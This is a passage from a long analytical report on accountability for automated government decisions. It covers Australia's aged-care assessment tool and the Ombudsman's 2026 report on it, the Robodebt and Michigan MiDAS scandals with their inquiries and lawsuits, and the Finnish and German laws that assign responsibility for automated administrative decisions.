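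It is not clear what the reviewers corrected. If the Rules bind the delegate to the algorithm's result, they presumably bind the department's reviewer too. A review could then succeed if the assessor entered a wrong answer or the applicant produced new evidence, but not merely because an accurate assessment resulted in too low a level. In October 2025 officials exchanged example scenarios involving the team that reviews decisions, and one thought that some draft instructions still raised "the authority issue". The department redacted most of that exchange.

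### The Ombudsman's investigation

In April 2026, the Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the assessment system. Critics objected that he was not examining the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people.

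The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). In a passage quoted by Orange City Life, he wrote that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. He also thought that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". The government's main reason for removing the override was consistency, so this finding weakens its case.

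Assessors use clinical judgement when they gather information, but the law does not let them use it to change the result. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the report, calls this a contradiction and says the restriction covers eligibility and priority as well as funding. Assessors still help draw up the support plan and approve some services, within the limits set by the algorithm.

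Anderson found that the public could not learn from the available information how an assessor's answers led to a result, and called the IAT a "technological black box". A departmental official had written a year earlier that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an expert who had the equations could follow every step that applicants could not see. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but thought it unclear whether outsiders could reproduce an assessment from it.

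He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on the Robodebt welfare-debt scheme. The commission had recommended that people be able to seek review and get an explanation they can understand, and that the public be able to see the rules and algorithms behind decisions. It had also recommended a body to scrutinise automated decision-making.

The department defended the IAT by citing the 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed in 2024-25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he found that public statements about this work gave the impression that it applied to the current system, on which there had been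 no meaningful consultation.

The investigation also found problems in the work still done by people. The department had not ensured that contractors met their quality-control obligations or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. It also made too little use of complaints to find faults. These failures matter more than they would in a system with an override, because if an unqualified assessor enters a wrong answer, no one at the assessment can reject the formula's result.

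Anderson's report is strong evidence that the department failed to explain and supervise the system properly. It does not show that the IAT gives worse results than the assessors did before, because he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that the provider body Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These examples show what can go wrong, but they are not a random sample, and Ageing Australia's members receive more funding when people are given a higher classification.

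A proper test of the tool would follow people after their assessments and check whether the services they received led to good outcomes at each level of need. According to the Hindustan Times article, there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from assessment answers how much support people would need. The article adds that funding set by the algorithm may be systematically lower than experts would set, and that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. But errors in different tests could partly cancel out, so only a study of outcomes would show how large the combined error is.

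### An override on the spot or a referral

The most far-reaching of Anderson's ten recommendations is that Parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision when the algorithm's outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, according to EconoTimes, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

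The Senate had already voted for something similar on 2 July 2026, when it passed a bill sponsored by the conservative Coalition, the Greens and Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). David Batt MP's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* (2026) describes the aim as putting "the assessor back in charge". The bill would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when their clinical judgement showed it was wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had got it wrong could ask for a reassessment.

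The Labor government opposed the bill and in August stopped debate on it in the House of Representatives, where it has a majority. Labor senator Anita Green argued that such broad discretion could make assessments less fair and delay access to care. Assessors would need time to write reasons, and someone would have to check them. But a person who gets the wrong level and asks for a review also waits, and the department has to decide the case twice.

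Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that, as the Senate voted, Rae promised the government would devise its own form of human oversight. The plan that followed would let assessors refer a result to the System Governor, the Act's title for the head of the department, who could change it in "extenuating circumstances". According to Aged Care Insite, Rae called the plan a safety net for people "whose circumstances don’t fit neatly into a tool".

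According to Liao, the escalation pathway lets assessors revise the information they entered, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. If the new route works the same way, it will do little about a faulty formula. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and more detail on how to appeal.

The government expects the route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. Anderson welcomed the new route but doubted that referral to the department would be enough. He wanted a full review of the legislation and of the rules behind the algorithm.

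A Senate inquiry into the program reached a similar view. The Senate had asked for it on 4 November 2025, three days after the program began, according to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025). Its original terms concentrated on access, prices and co-payments, but the committee's interim report also called for a change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. An assessor who had seen an applicant struggle to get out of her chair could then correct the result, whereas under the government's January route the assessor would have to persuade someone in the department who had never met the applicant that the case was exceptional.

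## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: who answered for the harm

Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change a result, but they do meet the applicant. Two earlier systems usually produced results without any official looking at the file. Australia's Robodebt scheme used one to raise welfare debts, and Michigan's unemployment agency used the other to accuse people of fraud. Both systems were rule-based, so investigators could trace a wrong result to a rule that somebody had chosen, but it was much harder to hold anyone accountable for that choice.

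### A debt made by division

Robodebt went through several official versions between July 2015 and November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of the later inquiries. People on Australian benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the average with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked them to explain. If they did not reply, or could not prove what they had earned, it treated the average as their real income and demanded money back.

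Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore records A$1,000 of undeclared earnings for each fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), she appears to owe A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, when she owes nothing.

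Income averaging works only for people who earn about the same all year, and many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, notes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it was a particular problem for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

The method was unlawful because social security legislation required the department to work out what a person had received in the relevant fortnight, and neither an annual average nor a person's failure to respond shows that. The scheme went back to the 2010-11 tax year, so some people had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a debt that the department had never established. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. That November,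 the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student.

### The search that officers no longer made

The department had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch had only prompted a review. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, usually tried to contact the person, and sought records from third parties such as employers. The Robodebt proposal projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion. To carry out that many interventions, the department stopped having officers search for evidence and left recipients to find it.

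The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people involved in Robodebt, accepts that officers had long used averaging as a last resort when their searches found too little information. Two of the scheme's designers honestly believed that automating this last resort changed nothing in principle.

An officer who relied on an average alone had no better evidence of fortnightly income than the software did. Officers who searched for other evidence made debts based on averages alone rarer, but their searches did not make averaging lawful. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer's summary of the official inquiry's message: "There should have been a human in the loop." An official who merely approved each average would have changed very little, because the useful check was telephoning the employer.

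### Six people and two inquiries

After a change of government, a royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That commission reported on the six in March 2026 and agreed with the royal commission about only two of them.

| Person | Main part in the scheme | Royal Commission's view | Anti-corruption finding |
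|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager at Human Services | Design | Knew that the Cabinet paper omitted averaging and did nothing to correct it | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Approval | May have known that the Cabinet paper was misleading, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Approval and defence | Knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee; blocked legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
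| Serena Wilson, deputy head of Social Services | Defence | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, official at Social Services | Defence | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Legal advice | Dishonestly withheld advice, then overstated the case for averaging | No corrupt conduct |

Withnell's case shows that a finding of corruption may explain little of the harm. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had objected that averaging would require new legislation. In February 2015 Withnell told two of its officials that the revised proposal would not use averaging, and he deleted the reference to it from the draft Cabinet paper. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he intended to mislead them. But before a Cabinet committee approved the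 scheme on 25 March, both officials had realised that it did involve averaging and had come to believe that no new law was necessary.

So it took more than Withnell's deception to produce Robodebt. The investigation also blamed a rushed timetable, a compliance branch with a "profound ignorance" of social security law, and the failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. It criticised Malisa Golightly, a senior official who had died before the Royal Commission began, for putting unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver. Competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the proposal in that form, but nobody obtained it, an omission that did not amount to corruption.

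In February 2015, Morrison received a document warning that the proposal needed a change in the law, but the paper he took to Cabinet in March indicated that it did not. The anti-corruption investigators accepted his evidence that he had not seen an inconsistency. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers on the committee relied mainly on the finance department's summaries. The investigators concluded that he was entitled to rely on his officials, who had failed to warn him.

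They added that a minister is ultimately responsible for the papers he brings to Cabinet, though not necessarily because of any personal failing. This resembles the arrangement in *Carltona*, where officials could act for a minister because he would answer to Parliament for them. But Morrison's government lost office in 2022 and he left Parliament in February 2024, so Parliament could no longer hold him to account as a minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the outcome as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that ministers can escape responsibility for their policies simply by saying nobody advised them.

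### Defending the scheme

By the end of 2016 recipients and journalists were complaining publicly about false debts, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. Officials could have stopped the scheme then. The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on averaging, but Wilson left it out of her first response to the Ombudsman. When she later supplied it, she misleadingly suggested that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman found the system consistent with the legislation, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

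Wilson seems to have believed for some time that the scheme would not use averaging, because Human Services had assured her it wouldn't. Her position would have been much better if she had told the Ombudsman that. Instead she defended what Human Services had done, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that her conduct in doing so was corrupt.

At Human Services, Golightly had worried that outside legal advice might "scare the horses", and the department never sought it. The Royal Commission blamed Campbell for that decision, but the later investigators thought Golightly had most likely made it. They also found it unlikely that anyone other than Golightly or Campbell had decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver its final report on the scheme's faults. The reason was fear that the report would become public, although PwC had already presented its main criticisms to the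 minister.

Several ministers defended Robodebt in public. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* summarises Holmes's criticisms of them. Holmes condemned as "reprehensible" the media strategy that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used to counter-attack critics. She found that Christian Porter and Stuart Robert had made misleading statements to the media, and that Michael Keenan had failed to satisfy himself that the scheme was legal. She considered that only Marise Payne could not reasonably have been expected to know of the legal concerns.

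The staff who operated the scheme fared better. Some had warned their managers, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote directly to Campbell in 2017 about wrong debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department's successor, Services Australia, consult front-line staff when designing new programs and give them a better way to report problems.

### Breaches without sanctions

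The Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the code of conduct for federal officials, investigated 16 people. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had breached the code a total of 97 times. The New Daily (2024) reported that Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond adequately to public criticism and whistleblowers. The inquiry also found breaches by Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, who had questioned the scheme's legality before it ended.

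The code allows the government to demote, fine or dismiss a serving official. Campbell and Leon had already left, so the government could do little more than publish the findings. The Royal Commission had foreseen this problem and recommended that the law allow formal disciplinary declarations against former officials and agency heads.

In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission announced that it would not pursue the six Robodebt referrals, partly because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It also said that it "cannot grant a remedy or impose a sanction" (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). Hundreds of people complained. The commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then decided that an investigation was justified. A deputy commissioner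 heard evidence in private over 35 days.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that prosecutors cannot use the evidence each gave to the investigation, such as Withnell's admission that he had always known the scheme involved averaging. Witnesses before the commission cannot refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves, and in return the law bars the use of their answers against them in a criminal trial. Compelling answers made it easier to establish what happened, but the investigators thought a jury would have reasonable doubt without them.

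The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports her reaction. The commission made no recommendations because it considered the reforms that followed the Royal Commission enough to prevent similar corruption.

### What the government paid

The Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt in 2020. It refunded about A$750 million it had collected and stopped pursuing roughly another A$1 billion, though it had no right to either sum. It also paid A$112 million, including legal costs, for hundreds of thousands of people. News reports often value the settlement at A$1.8 billion, which includes the refunds and the debts it stopped pursuing.

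Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, said ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered much more about what officials knew, and the claimants' lawyers used this to reopen the case and allege misfeasance, a deliberate or reckless abuse of public office. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, so the evidence of what individuals knew made a large difference to the victims even though those individuals did not pay.

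Payments could not undo the worst harm. Holmes identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and was confident there had been others.

### Michigan: fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. One of its rules, known as income spreading, closely resembled Robodebt's averaging. It spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had earned US$6,500 before losing her job in the sixth week appeared to have earned US$500 in each of the 13 weeks.

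MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to reply, but the questionnaire often went only to an online account that she had stopped checking when she found work. MiDAS issued a finding of fraud if she did not reply or chose an answer that the program's rules treated as incriminating. Under Robodebt, a failure to reply had counted as evidence of income rather than dishonesty. The agency could demand the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect the money from her wages and tax refunds.

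The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and later reviewed the old ones. Its first count, released in December 2016, covered 22,427 automated findings and reversed 93 per cent of them. A fuller count followed in August 2017:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

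Together these make about 44,000 false findings, or 70 per cent of the total. "False" here means that the finding of fraud could not stand, so some of these people may still have been overpaid by honest mistake.

The second row is just as troubling as the first. Staff had some part in those cases, yet nearly half of the findings were still wrong, which amounts to about 10,000 false accusations. Human involvement would therefore have been a weak defense of MiDAS. The figures also do not establish that human involvement halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to people or to the computer at random. Staff may have received the clearer cases, or the harder ones.

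### Suing the employees: Cahoo

American claimants usually can't recover damages from a state in federal court, but federal law lets them sue individual officials who violate their constitutional rights. In 2017 Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued several managers at the agency, along with three companies that had worked on MiDAS (SAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG). They argued that the fraud findings had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond.

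The managers relied on qualified immunity, a rule created by the US Supreme Court that protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Earlier decisions must have made it plain to any reasonable official that conduct of this kind was unlawful, and a general right to fair treatment is not specific enough. The rule is meant to let officials make difficult decisions without fear of ruin, but a new kind of automated system may have no close precedent.

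That argument failed at first. In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), the federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the right to notice and a hearing before losing such benefits had been clearly established for decades, whatever technology an agency used. It let the due process claim against the managers continue, but granted them immunity from claims of unequal treatment and unreasonable seizure. The ruling came early in the case, when the judges had to assume the claimants' allegations were true.

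The claimants then had to show what each manager had done, because an official is liable only for his or her own conduct. In June 2023 the case returned to the Sixth Circuit as *Cahoo v SAS Institute*, and the court held that qualified immunity protected the agency supervisors. This defence works well in a large software project, where one person approves the contract, another the fraud rules and a third the wording of the notice. A claimant may struggle to prove that any one of them knowingly deprived her of a hearing.

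The contractors could not assume that they shared the state's legal protection, because the US Supreme Court has refused qualified immunity to guards employed by a private prison company. They could still argue that they built what the state ordered and that the state made the fraud findings. No court appears to have ordered a MiDAS contractor or employee to pay damages to a claimant.

### Suing the agency: Bauserman

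Grant Bauserman and two other claimants took a different route in 2015. They sued the agency itself in Michigan's own courts, under the state constitution, and did not have to prove which official was at fault. It took them seven years to establish that they could seek damages:

- In 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals held that they had sued too late, because time ran from the agency's notices of fraud.
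- In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling for Bauserman and one other claimant. Time ran from when the agency took their money, though the third claimant was still too late.
- Later in 2019 the Court of Appeals held that the state constitution allowed a claim of this kind.
- In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court agreed, by four votes to three.

The majority reasoned that a constitutional right means little if the state can violate it without paying, at least where the legislature has provided no adequate remedy. The dissenting judges thought creating a right to damages was the legislature's job. Three months later the state agreed to settle for US$20 million, in addition to the roughly US$21 million it had already refunded.

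The claimants in *Bauserman* got further than those in *Cahoo* because they had to prove what the agency did, and the agency had already admitted most of it in its own review. As in Australia, taxpayers paid, and nobody had to say who had approved income spreading.

### Where the blame fell

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where attention focused on operators who had limited control over what the machinery did and poor information about it.

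Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS closely followed the pattern Elish warned about. The Royal Commission mainly criticised ministers, agency heads and senior managers, and the defendants in *Cahoo* were not the clerks who answered the telephone. One reason is that both governments had removed most of the officials who would otherwise have approved the results, so few were left to blame. Elish's warning applies better to a system like IPIC, where a caseworker's name is on every accepted recommendation.

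Both cases also had unusually thorough investigations. Australia's inquiries could demand emails and draft Cabinet papers, which led them to look beyond front-line staff. An ordinary complaint about one debt would have gone no further than the person who handled it.

If anyone served as a crumple zone, it was the claimant, although this stretches Elish's term because claimants do not operate the system. The claimant was the last person who could correct the error, had very little time or information to do so, and was blamed when she failed. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* notes that people took out loans, used credit cards or drew on their pensions to pay Robodebt demands. Many must have assumed that the government's figures were right.

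### Australia's unfinished law

The Royal Commission recommended the safeguards that the Ombudsman later found missing in aged care. It also recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted the recommendation on legislation. The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation in January 2025.

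No government bill has followed. In early November 2026, the department was still working on a framework and had given no date for a draft, according to the Tin Tức news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. The report covered *Computer Says No*, a study by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body. The centre warned that Australia risked repeating Robodebt and called for compulsory audits, a public register of systems and an independent regulator.

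Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to review. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November. An earlier policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), also proposed that for high-risk uses an official should have to check the result and be free to override it, while a named person answers for the system as a whole. That division would have mattered in Robodebt, because an officer checking a single debt could not have settled whether averaging was lawful.

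Existing policy has a large gap. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions is voluntary. The government's AI policy, updated in December 2025, requires agencies to name an accountable official for each use of AI, but Chaney points out that it does not cover software without AI. The policy would not have applied to Robodebt, which only compared and divided numbers, and by Chaney's reading it does not cover the aged-care tool either.

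Even a good statute might address only part of the problem. The welfare law scholar Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that recent and planned reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures. Robodebt supports this view, because the government promised the savings in its budget before anyone had settled whether the method was legal.

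From 10 December 2026, Privacy Act amendments passed in 2024 will require an organisation to disclose in its privacy policy when it uses personal information in a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the kinds of information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it helps people make. The duty also applies if the program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, so having an official approve the result does not necessarily avoid it. Gregor, Wong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automated Decision Making*, a law firm's guide, that it may be hard to tell which partly automated systems meet the threshold.

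The duty applies equally to AI and fixed rules, which closes part of the gap that Chaney describes. But it requires only a general statement in a privacy policy. An agency does not have to tell a person that software decided her case or how it reached the result. The government has said it supports a right to ask for meaningful information about significant automated decisions, but has left that to a later round of privacy reform. Under the new duty alone, Human Services could have disclosed that it used tax records to calculate debts without mentioning that it divided a year's income by 26.

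## Finland, Germany and Italy: laws that assign responsibility for automated decisions

Finland has had a general law on automated decisions since May 2023, while Australia is still preparing one. The Finnish law lets software decide many cases without an official approving the result, provided that particular people are responsible for the rules the software applies. Germany has had a general rule since 2017, and Italy's highest administrative court set out principles in 2019, but neither ties responsibility to particular people as closely as the Finnish law does.

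### Finland: officials answer for what they do

Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Someone who suffers a loss or a violation of rights because of an official's unlawful conduct may demand that the official be punished and may claim damages from the public body or the official.

Section 118 also covers people who contribute to a decision. In some Finnish procedures, an official called a presenter prepares the case, recommends an outcome, and is responsible for the resulting decision unless they record a dissent. Software that recommends refusing a rent claim has a similar role but cannot be prosecuted.

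Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, Perustuslakivaliokunta, checks bills against the constitution before they pass. Sofia Heikkonen, Ida Koivisto and Riikka Koulu explain in the Finnish chapter of TemaNord (2024), a report on digital administration in the Nordic and Baltic countries, that the committee's members are politicians who hear evidence from legal scholars. In 2018 the government proposed letting the immigration service decide cases entirely by computer. It argued that the experts who set and could change the program's rules already worked under official accountability. The committee replied in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp*, adopted in February 2019, that such indirect responsibility did not satisfy section 118 of the constitution.

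The government's next bill made the service's director general responsible for the procedure and for every automated decision. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), the committee called this arrangement "illusory and artificial". The bill left unclear which acts the director general would answer for when no human controlled the individual decisions. It also implied that nobody else could be responsible, contrary to section 118. The committee insisted that the rules on responsibility match the facts, a standard that would be hard to reconcile with Australia's deeming provisions.

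The committee also wanted the government to examine automation as a whole before introducing any more bills on single fields. Automated decisions were routine by then. According to *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 81/2022 vp*, the committee's January 2023 opinion on the general legislation, the tax administration was making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year. Kela, the social insurance institution, was making about 70,000 that ended people's housing allowance.

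### Which decisions software may make

Finland's main conditions for automating decisions are in an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023). They apply when software concludes a case without a person checking and approving the decision. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case requires individual consideration, or if an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official might decide whether two flatmates form one household and leave the software to calculate their allowance.

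The government's draft would have allowed automation where the authority had concluded in advance that a case needed no individual consideration. The committee pointed out that lawfulness would then depend on the authority's opinion, even if it was wrong. The enacted text omits the reference to the authority's conclusion. An authority must still consider the question beforehand, but a court can review whether the case really needed individual consideration.

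A close reading of the statute may not answer that question. The committee warned that the principle of proportionality can require an authority to consider the circumstances even when the wording of the law is very clear. For example, a program can easily apply a rule that ends an allowance if the recipient misses a deadline, but someone who missed it because she was in hospital may have a good case for different treatment.

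Some agencies are cautious about which decisions they automate. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions against customers. If it does not accept a customs declaration, an official generally decides the case after the customer has had a chance to respond.

Finland's legislation excludes machine learning by defining the rules for automated decisions as ones that a natural person has drawn up in advance. The definition is in the companion act on information management, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), which also requires the rules to be based on the law that applies to the decision. Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu read the reform as excluding both data-driven techniques and decisions that require human discretion. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, states that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

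### Who answers for the program

Before an authority starts using an automated procedure, it must make a formal deployment decision and publish it on its website. The decision states the legal basis, lists the supporting documents and identifies who made it. If a change requires the authority to reconsider the conditions for automation, the authority must make a new decision.

The authority must also record who is responsible for each duty under the information management act. It has to identify:

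- the person who approves the documentation of the rules, and whose task is to check that its content is lawful
- the person responsible for quality assurance before launch and whenever the procedure changes
- the person responsible for monitoring quality and dealing with errors once the system is running

The documentation must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, how it provides for investigating a case and hearing the person concerned, and how it gives reasons for a decision or why none are required. The authority must be able to show, for at least five years, which rules were used to decide a particular case and where a human took part. In the Australian youth allowance case *Schouten*, such a record would have given the tribunal the explanation it needed.

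The information management act extends the criminal liability of officials to employees on ordinary contracts when they carry out these duties, although a court cannot remove them from office. Finnish criminal law also punishes negligent breaches of official duty unless they are minor. Nobody in the Robodebt scheme had to sign a document confirming that income averaging was lawful. A Finnish official who signed such a document without checking the statute would be much easier to identify than those responsible for Robodebt, and might have committed an offence.

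The committee had rejected indirect responsibility in 2019, but it accepted this model, apparently because each person now answers for performing a specific legal duty instead of for millions of decisions that he or she never saw. It required clearer drafting first. It objected to the bill's language about "producing" decisions in an "automated operating process", because deciding people's rights is an exercise of public power, not the production of a service. It also noted that unclear rules could weaken officials' own legal protection.

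Under this model, there may still be no one to punish if everyone does their job carefully and the rule turns out to be wrong. Several people may also share the blame, as in Michigan, although a Finnish court would have a record of who was responsible for what. The Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of the government's actions, also supervises automated systems in public administration. The chancellor can reprimand an authority or bring charges, but cannot change its decisions.

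### The route to a human

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision about an individual only if that person can ask it to reconsider the whole decision free of charge. Software cannot decide the request. The authority does not have to offer this review if it has granted everything the person asked for and nobody else is affected. It must state in the decision that software made it and where to find the decision to deploy the system. But the law exempts automated decisions from the usual requirement to name someone who can give further information, so the person may know who approved the system but have no named person to contact.

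The committee thought that telling people only afterwards was not enough. EU data protection law requires an authority to inform people when it starts collecting their data, for instance when they begin filling in an application.

Finnish tax law contains an exception to human review. Under *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), software may decide a taxpayer's request in some circumstances, including when the taxpayer presents a new claim or new evidence and succeeds. The exception does little harm in that case, because few people want a human to reconsider a decision in their favour.

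The larger weakness is that many people never ask for a review. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko read all the statements submitted while the legislation was being drafted and concluded that the reform had proceeded on the administration's terms. The University of Helsinki's article about their work describes the risk in its title, *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. Someone who does not understand a refusal, or is too ill to respond, will not report its mistakes. The authority's duty to monitor results partly addresses this problem. Finnish Customs, for example, selects some cases for manual handling, both at random and by risk criteria.

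### When an official approves the result

None of these safeguards applies when an official approves a program's recommendation. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains that it is not using automated decision-making under the Administrative Procedure Act when its system drafts a decision and an official verifies and finalises it. In that case, the office does not need a deployment decision for the system, and the rules behind the draft need not come from a person. Under section 118, the official is responsible for the result.

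Finnish law could therefore be harder on the official in the rent case than on the people who built her software. She might face personal liability for a recommendation she had neither the time nor the information to test. She could argue that the Act treats a decision as automated unless a person both checks and approves it, and that clicking "approve" on an unopened file is not checking. If a court agreed, the authority would have automated the decision without meeting the conditions. Under *SCHUFA*, EU law could lead to a similar result if officials relied strongly enough on the recommendation.

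The legislation also does not cover the earlier stages of a case. The committee noted that authorities use software to select cases for human handling, and suggested considering separate rules for this. Until Parliament passes such rules, a learning system could influence which claimants authorities scrutinise closely without making a decision in the Act's sense.

### Germany: no discretion, no margin of assessment

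Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Under the section, the result is an administrative act, so a claimant can challenge it whether or not an official reached a conclusion, which avoids the problem in *Pintarich*.

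In German law, an authority has discretion when it can choose the outcome. If a statute says that an authority "may" waive a debt, section 35a requires a human to decide whether to waive it. A margin of assessment concerns whether the legal conditions for a decision are met. German courts recognise this margin in a few fields, such as marking exams and appraising civil servants, and do not replace the authority's view with their own.

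Most vague legal terms give officials no such margin. An official deciding whether a trader is "unreliable" has to judge the person's conduct, but the courts review the decision in full because they treat only one answer as correct. Section 35a does not expressly stop a program from making this decision. The German limit so depends on how closely courts review a decision, which can be a poor guide to how much judgement the decision takes. The Finnish test is closer to the practical difficulty because it depends on whether anything in the case needs individual consideration.

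The reverse problem arises when a statute uses the word "may" but guidelines settle almost every case, or the facts leave only one lawful outcome. Some German lawyers would allow automation in these cases. On a strict reading, the authority still has discretion and so cannot automate the decision. The strict reading has the practical advantage that a claimant with an unusual reason for an exception can explain it to a person.

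German tax and social benefits authorities, which make huge numbers of similar decisions, follow their own codes instead of section 35a. These codes allow full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and they do not repeat section 35a's express bar on fully automating discretionary decisions. Parliament can also permit more automation in a later statute, because section 35a is ordinary legislation.

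Another German rule would help the rent claimant more. It requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would otherwise miss. If she wrote on the form that the savings belonged to her mother, the authority would have to take that into account, whereas Australia's aged-care algorithm ignores free-text fields.

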